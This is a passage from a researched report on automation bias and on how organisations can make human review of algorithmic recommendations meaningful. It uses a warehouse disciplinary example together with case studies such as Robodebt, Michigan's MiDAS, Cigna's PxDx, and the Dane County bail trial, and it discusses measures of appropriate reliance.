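*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 paper on depression care, suggested delaying the AI's advice or asking psychiatrists to judge first. Nobody had tested either approach in psychiatric care at the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a later experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking).

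One possible reason is that forcing can only bring out knowledge people already have. Participants working alone found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, but someone who can't predict violence unaided gains little from an extra minute to think.

Medical studies from before AI had similar results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after they were taught about cognitive errors and how to counter them. In other research, training medical students in cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors.

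### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | What happens in the warehouse | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The manager records a view, then sees the recommendation | It leaves a record of what the advice changed | The first view can become an anchor |
| Advice on request | The manager clicks to see the recommendation | It costs almost nothing | Clicking can become a habit |
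| Delay | The recommendation appears after a wait | It is easy to build | The manager can do something else meanwhile |
| Two readers and a third | Two managers judge separately, and another settles disagreements | Neither can lean on the other | It at least doubles the work |
| Reasons both ways | The manager explains agreement as well as disagreement | Agreeing is no longer the quicker choice | The reasons can become stock phrases |

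Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the first three. Having the manager judge first is still the best default, because the company can't otherwise tell whether the recommendation changed the manager's mind.

A manager who has written "warn" before seeing the recommendation may defend that view against good evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) acknowledges this risk in a protocol for accountants. The accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's output with its sources, checks it, and signs a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted and rejected. The paper also warns that such checks can become a formality, and it doesn't test whether the protocol improves judgement.

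Recording the manager's first view as a probability, along with the strongest fact against it, should make it easier to abandon. The company should also ask why the manager's view or confidence changed, because a manager who becomes more confident only out of trust in the AI has learned nothing more about the picker. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output, and could then revise their assessments. When they changed a rating, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as greater trust in the AI. When only their confidence changed, the reason was usually trust in the AI.

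Two separate readers avoid the recommendation's influence if neither sees it. Breast screening offers a model: Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used double reading with consensus discussions, first without AI and then with it. In the version with a third reader, let each person be right with probability a, and let their errors be independent. The final decision is then right with probability

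a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If each person is right in 80% of cases (a = 0.8), the final decision is right in about 90%. The first two people disagree in 32% of cases, which then need a third reading, so 100 cases need 232 readings. But suppose all three are misled by the same recommendation in 15 of 100 cases, and each is still right in 80% overall. The final decision is then right in only about 84% of cases, a gain of about 4 percentage points over one person for more than twice the work.

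The tool can also replace one reader. In the imaginary hospital described earlier, the tool and the doctors disagree in 26 of 100 cases. If a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, decides those 26 and is independently right 80% of the time, about 93 diagnoses are correct, compared with 90 for the tool alone. This requires only 126 human readings. The gain in accuracy again depends on the doctors and the tool making errors independently.

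The case for written reasons is more about fairness than accuracy. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing is the fastest way to clear the queue. But people can write a reason without thinking carefully about the decision. In the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who had to write a response to each warning still followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with the warning alone or with no warning. A reason should at least cite a record in the picker's file, so that someone else can check it.

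Managers will probably prefer a procedure that asks less of them. In the meal experiment, people handled the AI's wrong suggestions best when they used the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses its procedure by a satisfaction survey could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

### Approving a stream of proposals from AI agents

The warehouse might one day use an AI agent that proposes 300 changes a day to routes and shifts, with a supervisor approving each one. Perhaps three would hurt someone, for example by assigning a picker with a back injury to heavy goods. At ten seconds per change, the supervisor would finish in 50 minutes but would hardly have looked at any of them. Checking them properly, at two minutes each, would take ten hours. The HBS AI Institute raises this worry about agents in a look back at Dell'Acqua's experiment, but offers no new measurements.

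Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a related task, reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. They gave 214 people five plans and drafts produced by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Participants first rated how ready the work was. Some then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a critical step changed or failed, some did both, and some just clicked "Proceed".

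People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than those who had no prompt and only clicked "Proceed". In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but they did not show that it works better than no prompt. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

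Reviewing a draft is also easier to take seriously than the two-hundredth approval of the day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people gradually stopped noticing repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings varied in appearance. They also cite a design that temporarily blocked risky actions and made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. Such interruptions presumably work best when they are rare.

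The company should therefore reduce the number of approvals before it redesigns the approval screen. Within fixed limits, the agent can make reversible changes on its own, such as swapping two similar aisles. It should be technically unable to take some actions, such as issuing a warning. If that leaves 15 proposals a day that affect someone's pay, health restrictions or shifts, reviewing each one for two minutes would take half an hour.

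For those 15, the supervisor can also judge first. Before opening a proposal, they write down what the change has to achieve and which workers or restrictions it must leave alone, then compare the proposal with their note. This adaptation is untested, and the results for writing plans are a reason to try it on proposals with known errors before relying on it.

### Twenty minutes for one flagged picker

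| Minutes | What the manager does | What the manager records |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Reads the hours, scanner faults, blocked aisles, order weights and picker's comments, with any recommendation hidden | Facts that could explain the week. If a documented fault or obstruction explains it, the manager drops the case here |
| 5–10 | Tells the picker that the review could lead to a warning, and asks what happened | The picker's account in the picker's own words |
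| 10–12 | Forms a first view | "Warn" or "drop", the chance that a warning is deserved, and the strongest fact on the other side |
| 12–13 | Opens the recommendation and its track record, if the software offers one | Whether it matches the first view |
| 13–17 | After a disagreement, checks the record most likely to settle it. After an agreement, looks for a fact that would make both wrong | What the manager checked and found |
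| 17–20 | Decides | A reason that cites a record, and the fact behind any change of mind |

A manager who moves from "drop" to "warn" without citing a new fact has probably deferred to the software. That case should go to a second manager, who reads the file without seeing the recommendation or the first manager's view.

Recording a first view adds about two minutes per file, or two hours a week for the sixty files on the screen. The conversation and the fault log take more time, but a fair review needs those anyway.

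Every case that may end in a warning justifies the full version. Final warnings and dismissals do more damage and are harder to undo, so they also justify two independent readers. An offer of training or a change of route needs only a first view and a one-line reason. Where tests show that the software beats managers and the managers have no extra evidence, forcing them to form a view first will mainly lead them to reject good advice.

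Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision considerably, and also adapting it to the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise treats need for cognition as a relevant difference between people. The warehouse should adapt the procedure only to the case, since a picker's protection shouldn't depend on the personality of whoever is on shift. It should also put a random tenth of the shorter reviews through the full version to find out what the short one misses.

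## Giving decision-makers the time and authority to disagree

The twenty-minute review works only if a shift manager has twenty minutes and can drop the case afterwards. Organisations often have a person review a system's output before it takes effect without giving them the time or authority to do so properly. To disagree with the software, a manager needs the power to change the outcome, evidence the software lacks, enough time for each case, training, and the assurance that a reasoned override won't count against them.

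### Providing the five conditions

| Condition | What the warehouse company provides | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | "Drop" ends the case, and no letter goes out until the manager has decided | Managers record disagreements that change nothing |
| Evidence the software lacks | The fault log, aisle records and a conversation with the picker | The manager sees only what the software used |
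| Time | Protected hours, calculated from the number of files | Decisions take less time than reading the file would |
| Training | Practice on past files, including some the software got wrong | Managers are unsure whether they may override |
| No penalty for a reasoned override | The company checks the quality of reviews and sets no target for overrides | Managers ask how many overrides are normal |

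Managers who can drop individual cases may still have no authority to change the method that selects them. If scanner faults put eight blameless pickers on the list every week, managers can drop all eight, but the next Friday's list will contain more. The company should therefore name someone who can suspend the list, and require that person to investigate whenever managers drop, say, five cases in a week for the same reason.

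Training should show people how the system fails. The EDPS recommends including real examples of wrong recommendations, and cites research in which people who saw failures during training showed less automation bias. It also reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and sometimes followed its output without question. A warehouse manager could practise on thirty old files, ten of them wrongly flagged, then see the correct answers.

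The last condition is the hardest to provide, because people work out what their employer wants even when nobody threatens them. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending saw recommendations from an AI system. For some, the system was designed to reduce bias, and for others it was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first, whether or not anyone had stated them. A shift manager whose bonus depends on the team's speed has a similar reason to sign warnings, even if the policy allows overrides.

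### Calculating the hours

The time needed for a week's reviews is

hours = N × m × (1 + s) ÷ 60

where N is the number of files, m is the minutes per file, and s is the share of files that a second manager also reads. The warehouse has sixty files a week (fifty flagged and ten unflagged) at twenty minutes each. If one file in ten needs a second reader, the work takes 22 hours.

Suppose ten shift managers each have two protected hours. The total of 20 hours is already too few to review all sixty files, and it falls to 16 if two managers are on leave. Sixteen hours are enough for 43 files, or about 36 flagged and seven unflagged. Each of the eight remaining managers would need two and three-quarter hours to get through all sixty, so the company should either plan for that much time per manager or flag fewer pickers. Reviewing all sixty files in 16 hours would cut each reading to about fourteen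 and a half minutes, and managers would probably drop the conversation with the picker first.

The company also needs a rule for cases that nobody has time to review. If 14 flagged cases remain and 76% of those pickers deserve a warning, closing the cases lets off ten or eleven people who deserved one. Sending the warning letters without reviewing the cases punishes three or four people who did not. If an unjust warning is three times as bad as a missed one, the two rules do about equal harm. Closing the cases is still better, because the company then bears the consequences of its own understaffing, and a picker who is persistently slow will appear on a later list.

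Lawsuits against Cigna, an American health insurer, also concern how little time was spent on each decision. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that a program called PxDx flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match an approved test or procedure, and that company doctors then denied them in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of about 29 full-time doctors for those two months.

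The doctors had the authority to stop a denial, but on this account they had no time to find out whether they should. The public learned of the practice from journalists who had obtained internal records. Nobody has established how many patients it harmed, since some of the 300,000 denials may have been correct. Cigna disputes the account. It says the process speeds up payment for routine tests and does not deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, ruling on whether the complaint was legally sufficient and not on the facts.

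### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government deliberately removed most of the conditions that let officers disagree, because the savings depended on removing them. Before 2015, officers at the Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 welfare files a year in which someone's declared income differed from tax records. They chose the files most likely to contain an overpayment and had time to contact the person and gather evidence. They could require employers to supply exact pay details, and they had the power to close the case.

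A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, examined the system that replaced these reviews. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system treated annual tax data as correct unless the recipient disproved it. If the recipient did not, the system averaged the year's income over fortnights and raised a debt. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

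From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. With the same staff, a review that used to take an hour would have had to take about 70 seconds. At the old pace, reviewing the 866,857 discrepancies in the scheme's first target would have taken 43 years. These cases also needed more care, because officers had already examined the most likely overpayments from the same years.

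Several people could have stopped the scheme or tried to:

- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on the income people actually received each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging.
- About 60% of the people in the 2015 pilot did not respond. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), this was far more than the budget had assumed, but a draft briefing for the head of Human Services never went forward.
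- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor, a help desk and two directors in 2016, and to the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with them.

Taylor's managers had targets of their own. Karen Harfield, who ran the compliance division, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022). A later inquiry into officials' conduct found that the department often regarded criticism as an obstacle to government policy, according to SBS. Macdonald (2023) notes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some staff told the Royal Commission they had felt silenced, and that some left the public service.

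More human involvement did not correct the method. The manual version of the scheme in 2015 had already greatly increased the use of averaging. In early 2017, after heavy criticism, the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. But the averaging remained, so even a careful officer could still produce a debt that the person did not owe.

The errors became public in December 2016, when people told journalists about debts they could easily disprove. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Tribunals ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the rulings did not end it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in April 2017 that the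 system complied with legislation. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

Counts of the people affected vary. The New Daily (2023) cites the responsible minister's figure of 433,000 victims and reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The government has since cancelled the debts based on averaging. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022.

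The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. Neither was referred for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions the two had made to the investigation. Better working conditions for frontline staff would therefore not have been enough, because people above them also kept evidence from those who could have changed the rule.

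### Michigan and Poland

Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from many of its fraud decisions. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its software, MiDAS, checked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, sent claimants a questionnaire, and could issue a finding of fraud if they did not answer. Those claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

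*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the agency's own review found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of staff involvement. But the 44% error rate shows that involving staff did not guarantee a sound decision.

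No employee had to look at a case in the first group, so only the claimants were in a position to object, some of whom learned of the finding when the state seized their wages or tax refunds. Their appeals and lawsuits exposed the problem. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state, which agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

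In Poland, employment office advisers looked at each case and could formally change the category that the algorithm had chosen from facts such as age, education and work history. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, managers who forbade overrides, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category was accurate or suited the person. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) that advisers changed fewer than one in a hundred classifications.

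A low override rate is not evidence of accuracy where managers forbid overrides. The EDPS does not estimate how many people were put in the wrong category. Digital-rights campaigners drew attention to the Polish system. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system's legal basis was inadequate, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline had much of what the Polish advisers lacked, and they often went against scores that a technical fault had made wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls in which workers could choose whether to investigate. When the correct score would have triggered the "mandatory screen-in" label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

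Later outcomes suggest that they were responding to real risk. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to assess calls before the score existed. The study did not vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered. It also can't show whether the lack of an explanation helped. Displaying the score's inputs might have revealed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

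A warehouse can copy all three features cheaply. New managers could spend their first month reviewing files without knowing which ones the software had flagged, so that they learn to assess a picker's week themselves before they start checking the software's list. The company should repeat this for a week or two each year, since people can lose a skill they rarely use.

The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. Workers therefore had discretion mainly over which calls to investigate.

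### Limited budgets of discretion

An override sometimes uses up something scarce, such as a hospital bed, a place in a hostel or a supervisor's patience. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who may make only K overrides over T decisions. Each decision reveals how much good an override would do, and the caseworker has to use one now or save it. The best rule is to override when the gain is at least

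threshold = expected future gain with k overrides left − expected future gain with k − 1 left

Suppose a company allowed a warehouse manager one more override this week, with two cases left to decide. In half of cases the list is right and an override gains nothing. In a quarter, an override would prevent a minor injustice, which is worth 2 points, and in a quarter it would prevent a serious one, which is worth 10. Saving the override for the last case is therefore worth ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3 points on average, so the manager should use it now to prevent a serious injustice but not a minor one. With three cases left, the threshold for using the override rises from 3 points to 4.75.

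Pokharel and colleagues prove, for a broad class of distributions, that how often the best decision-maker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of injustices and not on its scale. If every injustice became ten times as bad, the threshold for overriding would also rise tenfold, and the decision-maker would override exactly as often. It is better to save overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and to use them early and routinely when the gains are similar across cases.

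The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. When 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers sent someone to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower. The odds of any deviation from the pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though a backlog of weekend cases could explain that.

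These records offer only indirect evidence about decision-support systems. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Nobody had set the caseworkers a limit either. The results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that staff are more generous when they have more to give.

The model does show that, under a cap on overrides, a manager who was saving one would knowingly sign an unjust warning, and a picker's chances of having a warning dropped would depend on who else was on the list. Dropping a case takes only the time needed to review it, so the warehouse has no good reason for a cap. It could still create one by accident if managers believe that more than five overrides a month will bring awkward questions, because they will then ration their overrides to stay within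 five.

### Bias and inconsistency

Managers who can override freely may favor their friends or treat two pickers with the same record differently. The uneven overrides by Kentucky's bail judges lend this concern some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap further. Allegheny County's hotline workers had similar freedom, but the study found no sign that they used it in ways that disadvantaged Black children or families in poorer areas. So freedom to override doesn't always produce bias, but a company can't assume that its own managers will act like the hotline workers.

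Written reasons help only if someone compares them. A manager may accept "blocked aisle" from one picker and reject it from another, and each decision will look sensible by itself. The company should read the reasons side by side, grouped by type of excuse and by the pickers' backgrounds. Comparing managers' override rates is less reliable, because the night shift may have worse scanners. It is fairer to give all ten managers the same ten old files every quarter, ask them to decide separately, and discuss the ones they disagree on.

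The company can also limit overrides by type of case. In the earlier review of 200 flagged pickers, managers were right in 10 of the 12 cases they dropped because of a documented fault or obstruction, but in only 6 of the 28 they dropped for other reasons. Managers could keep full authority to drop cases with a documented fault or obstruction, but need a second manager's agreement to drop any others.

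Suppose the second manager reads the file independently and is right 70% of the time. They would then approve about 4.2 of the 6 correct overrides and 6.6 of the 22 wrong ones. With an unjust warning counted as three times as bad as a missed one, these overrides go from a net loss of 4 to a net gain of about 6:

3 × 4.2 − 6.6 = 6.0

The second readings come to about seven a week, close to the six in the staffing calculation. They will help less if both managers know the same gossip about the picker. The company should also require a second signature when a manager wants to warn someone and the software recommends against it. If only lenient decisions need approval, busy managers will have a reason to be harsh.

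Managers also need to learn how their decisions turned out, and appeals alone would mislead them. A picker may appeal an unjust warning, but nobody appeals when a manager wrongly drops a case. Managers who hear only about successful appeals will learn to warn fewer people, whether or not they were too harsh before. The company should instead have an experienced supervisor judge a random sample of warnings and dropped cases from the full files, without seeing the outcome, and give the manager the results with the reasons.

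## Testing whether people are really deciding

A manager with enough time, full authority and regular feedback may still sign whatever the software proposes. The company can't tell from its policy whether this is happening, so it has to test what managers do when the software is wrong. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide by itself.

### Two teams that override equally often

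Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, each either to warn a picker or to drop the case, and 900 of them are right. Two teams work with the same recommendations, and each overrides 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Overrides that were right | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations followed | 895 of 900 (99.4%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
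| Final decisions that were right | 940 | 860 |

Team A made 40 more correct decisions than the software would have made alone, and Team B made 40 fewer. Team B rejected 5% of the right recommendations and 5% of the wrong ones, so it would have done as well on average by rejecting 5% of all recommendations at random.

The override rate limits how many errors people can have caught. If the software made 100 errors and a team overrode 50 recommendations, the team can't have caught more than 50 of those errors. A very low rate is therefore a warning sign if the company knows the software is often wrong, but a higher rate doesn't show that anyone is catching errors.

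### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The company needs both rates in the table to measure this, because a manager can score perfectly on one by accepting every recommendation and on the other by rejecting every recommendation.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure separates following good advice from following bad advice. Most of the experiments also asked people for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system, but someone may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them.

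Even the share of right advice followed can mislead. A manager who would have warned the picker anyway has followed the recommendation without relying on it. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore used measures that start from the person's first view, recorded before the advice appears:

relative AI reliance = wrong first views changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first views that met right advice

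relative self-reliance = right first views kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first views that met wrong advice

Suppose both teams recorded a first view, and nobody abandoned a view that the software shared.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First view wrong, advice right | 180 | 180 |
| Changed to the right answer | 175 (97%) | 135 (75%) |
| First view right, advice wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Kept the right answer | 45 (75%) | 5 (25%) |

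Team B has two problems. Its managers were right less often when the software was wrong, so they may need better evidence or more training. They also gave up three-quarters of the correct views they did have, which may mean they are afraid to disagree.

Researchers use terms such as "over-reliance" inconsistently. Some count every accepted wrong recommendation, while others leave out cases where the person had already made the same mistake. The company should write down the denominator it uses before comparing its managers with anyone else's. It also shouldn't base its pass mark on the experiments, because 20 of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

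### Seeded cases

To calculate these rates, the company has to know which recommendations were wrong. Experienced supervisors can judge a random sample of cases by reading the full files. If the software is wrong in one case in ten, they have to read about 600 files to find 60 errors, which takes 200 hours at twenty minutes per file.

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong recommendation, placed among real cases to see whether the decision-maker catches it. Sixty of them take managers 20 hours. The warehouse company could introduce them in five steps:

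1. Choose closed files on which two supervisors separately reached the same answer, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Attach wrong recommendations that copy mistakes the software makes in practice, such as treating a scanner fault as idleness. Include some that wrongly advise dropping the case.
3. Prepare an equal number of test files with right recommendations. Otherwise a manager who rejects everything will get a perfect score.
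4. Add three files of each kind to the sixty that managers review every week. This costs two hours a week and produces 60 seeded errors in 20 weeks.
5. Make sure the software can't send a letter or change a personnel record on the strength of a test file.

In a seeded case, managers cannot interview the picker because there is no picker. The test file can contain a written statement instead, as long as some real files do too. Otherwise, managers will quickly recognise the tests. Seeded cases therefore do not test the quality of the interviews.

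If managers catch all n seeded errors, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If managers miss three of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the upper limit rises to about 12%. If ten managers share the 60 cases, each gets only six, and a manager who catches all six might still miss more than a third of such errors. The test can therefore show whether the procedure works, but not whether a particular manager is good at catching errors. It also covers only the kinds of error the company thought to include.

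Aviation researchers have long run similar tests in flight simulators. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that professional pilots made errors in around 55% of scenarios where they could have checked the information needed to catch a fault. If warehouse managers made errors that often, the company should treat the list as making the decisions, even if managers sign the letters.

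### Time, variation and second decisions

Seeded cases show whether managers catch errors but not why they miss them. Review times can help explain the misses. A very short time is proof that the manager didn't review the file properly, since nobody can review a medical claim in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged. A longer average can hide rushed reviews, because a manager who spends one minute on each of 30 files and 39 minutes on each of another 30 still averages 20 minutes. The company should therefore look at the whole spread of times. A long time proves little by itself, because the manager may have left the file open while doing something else, so the company should also check whether managers opened the fault log in the files where it mattered.

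Comparing managers is more informative if the company assigns files to them at random, so that nobody gets all the bad scanners. Suppose each manager reviews 156 files in six months and the average override rate is 20%. If managers differed only by chance, most would have rates between about 14% and 26%. Someone at 5% or 40% is working differently, and a supervisor should read their files to see whether the difference is good or bad. Similar rates are ambiguous too, because all the managers may be copying the software. Their first views should show whether they are.

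The company can also have a second manager decide a random sample of completed files again without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. Suppose the first manager followed a recommendation to warn in 100 files, and the second manager would warn in only 70 of them. Some of the 30 disagreements may have nothing to do with the recommendations, because managers also disagree when neither has seen one. If the second manager disagrees with 15 of 100 warnings that a colleague issued without seeing a recommendation, the recommendations probably account for about 15 of the 30.

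### The outcome of the option not taken

Supervisors can judge whether a picker deserved a warning, because the evidence is about a past week. Many other decisions depend on a prediction, and the decision determines whether anyone can check the prediction, because the organisation sees the result only for the option it chose. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains the other 300. Of those released, 105 fail to return to court. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 detained defendants would have returned if released, so the judge made between 105 and 405 errors.

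Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that an experiment can avoid part of the problem. If chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. So if judges who see the recommendation release more of these people, they must be wrongly restricting fewer of them. Nobody learns the total number of errors, but the difference between the groups is

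change in errors = change in bad releases − change in good releases

where each term is a share of all the cases in its group. This works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. A defendant who hears that the software expects them to abscond might behave differently as a result.

The software's performance without a judge is harder to measure. When the software recommends release and the judge refuses, no one can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. These outcomes are missing in both groups, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for the software's performance.

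### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score that made no significant difference to a judge's error rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A clerk in Dane County, Wisconsin, numbered new cases in sequence. The judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the defendant's age and criminal history only if the case number was even.

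The score uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no deposit. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

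The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The published analyses cover 1,891 people from the first year, with twelve months of follow-up for each. For missed court dates, the results were:

| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout provided (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, did not miss court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
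| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the printout, bad releases rose by about 0.2 percentage points and good releases fell by about 0.6, so errors rose by about 0.8 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for the characteristics of each case and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

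The trial also shows that a high agreement rate can overstate how much people rely on a recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the printout was provided and 69.9% when the judge never saw it, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

A null result doesn't prove that bail scores have no effect. The simple calculation above has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it could have missed a useful improvement of five points. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their adjusted estimates relatively precise, but they say that the data are interim and the analysis mainly illustrates their method.

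The trial also can't show how much judges vary, because it involved only one. An average can hide opposite effects on different groups. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. The prosecution and defence had access to the same information, according to A2J Lab's *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving the score to the judge and both sides, including any change in the lawyers' arguments.

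In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when those overrides help.

### How the effect changes with use

The judge in Dane County saw the score in about half of the cases and may have learned something from it that affected decisions in the other half. If so, the two groups would look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

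Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. People may come to accept its advice without checking, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when it is reliable, and a one-day test can't distinguish between these outcomes.

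Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to measure. In this invented example, managers' accuracy depends on their history with the warehouse software:

| Manager's history | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software | 80% |
| Has it for the first time today | 86% |
| Has had it for six months | 82% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 76% |

- The immediate effect is the gain on first use: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
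- The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use: 82 − 86 = −4 points.
- The global effect compares having the software throughout with never having it: 82 − 80 = +2 points. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares managers who have just lost the software with those who never had it: 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A company that tested the software only on its first day would expect three times the lasting benefit. A trial that showed the recommendation in a random half of each manager's files could be just as misleading. If seeing it in half the files changes managers as much as seeing it in all of them, the trial's results after six months would be 82% with the recommendation and 76% without it, a gain of six points. The true gain is two points, and the trial would overstate it because managers have become worse at deciding without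 the software.

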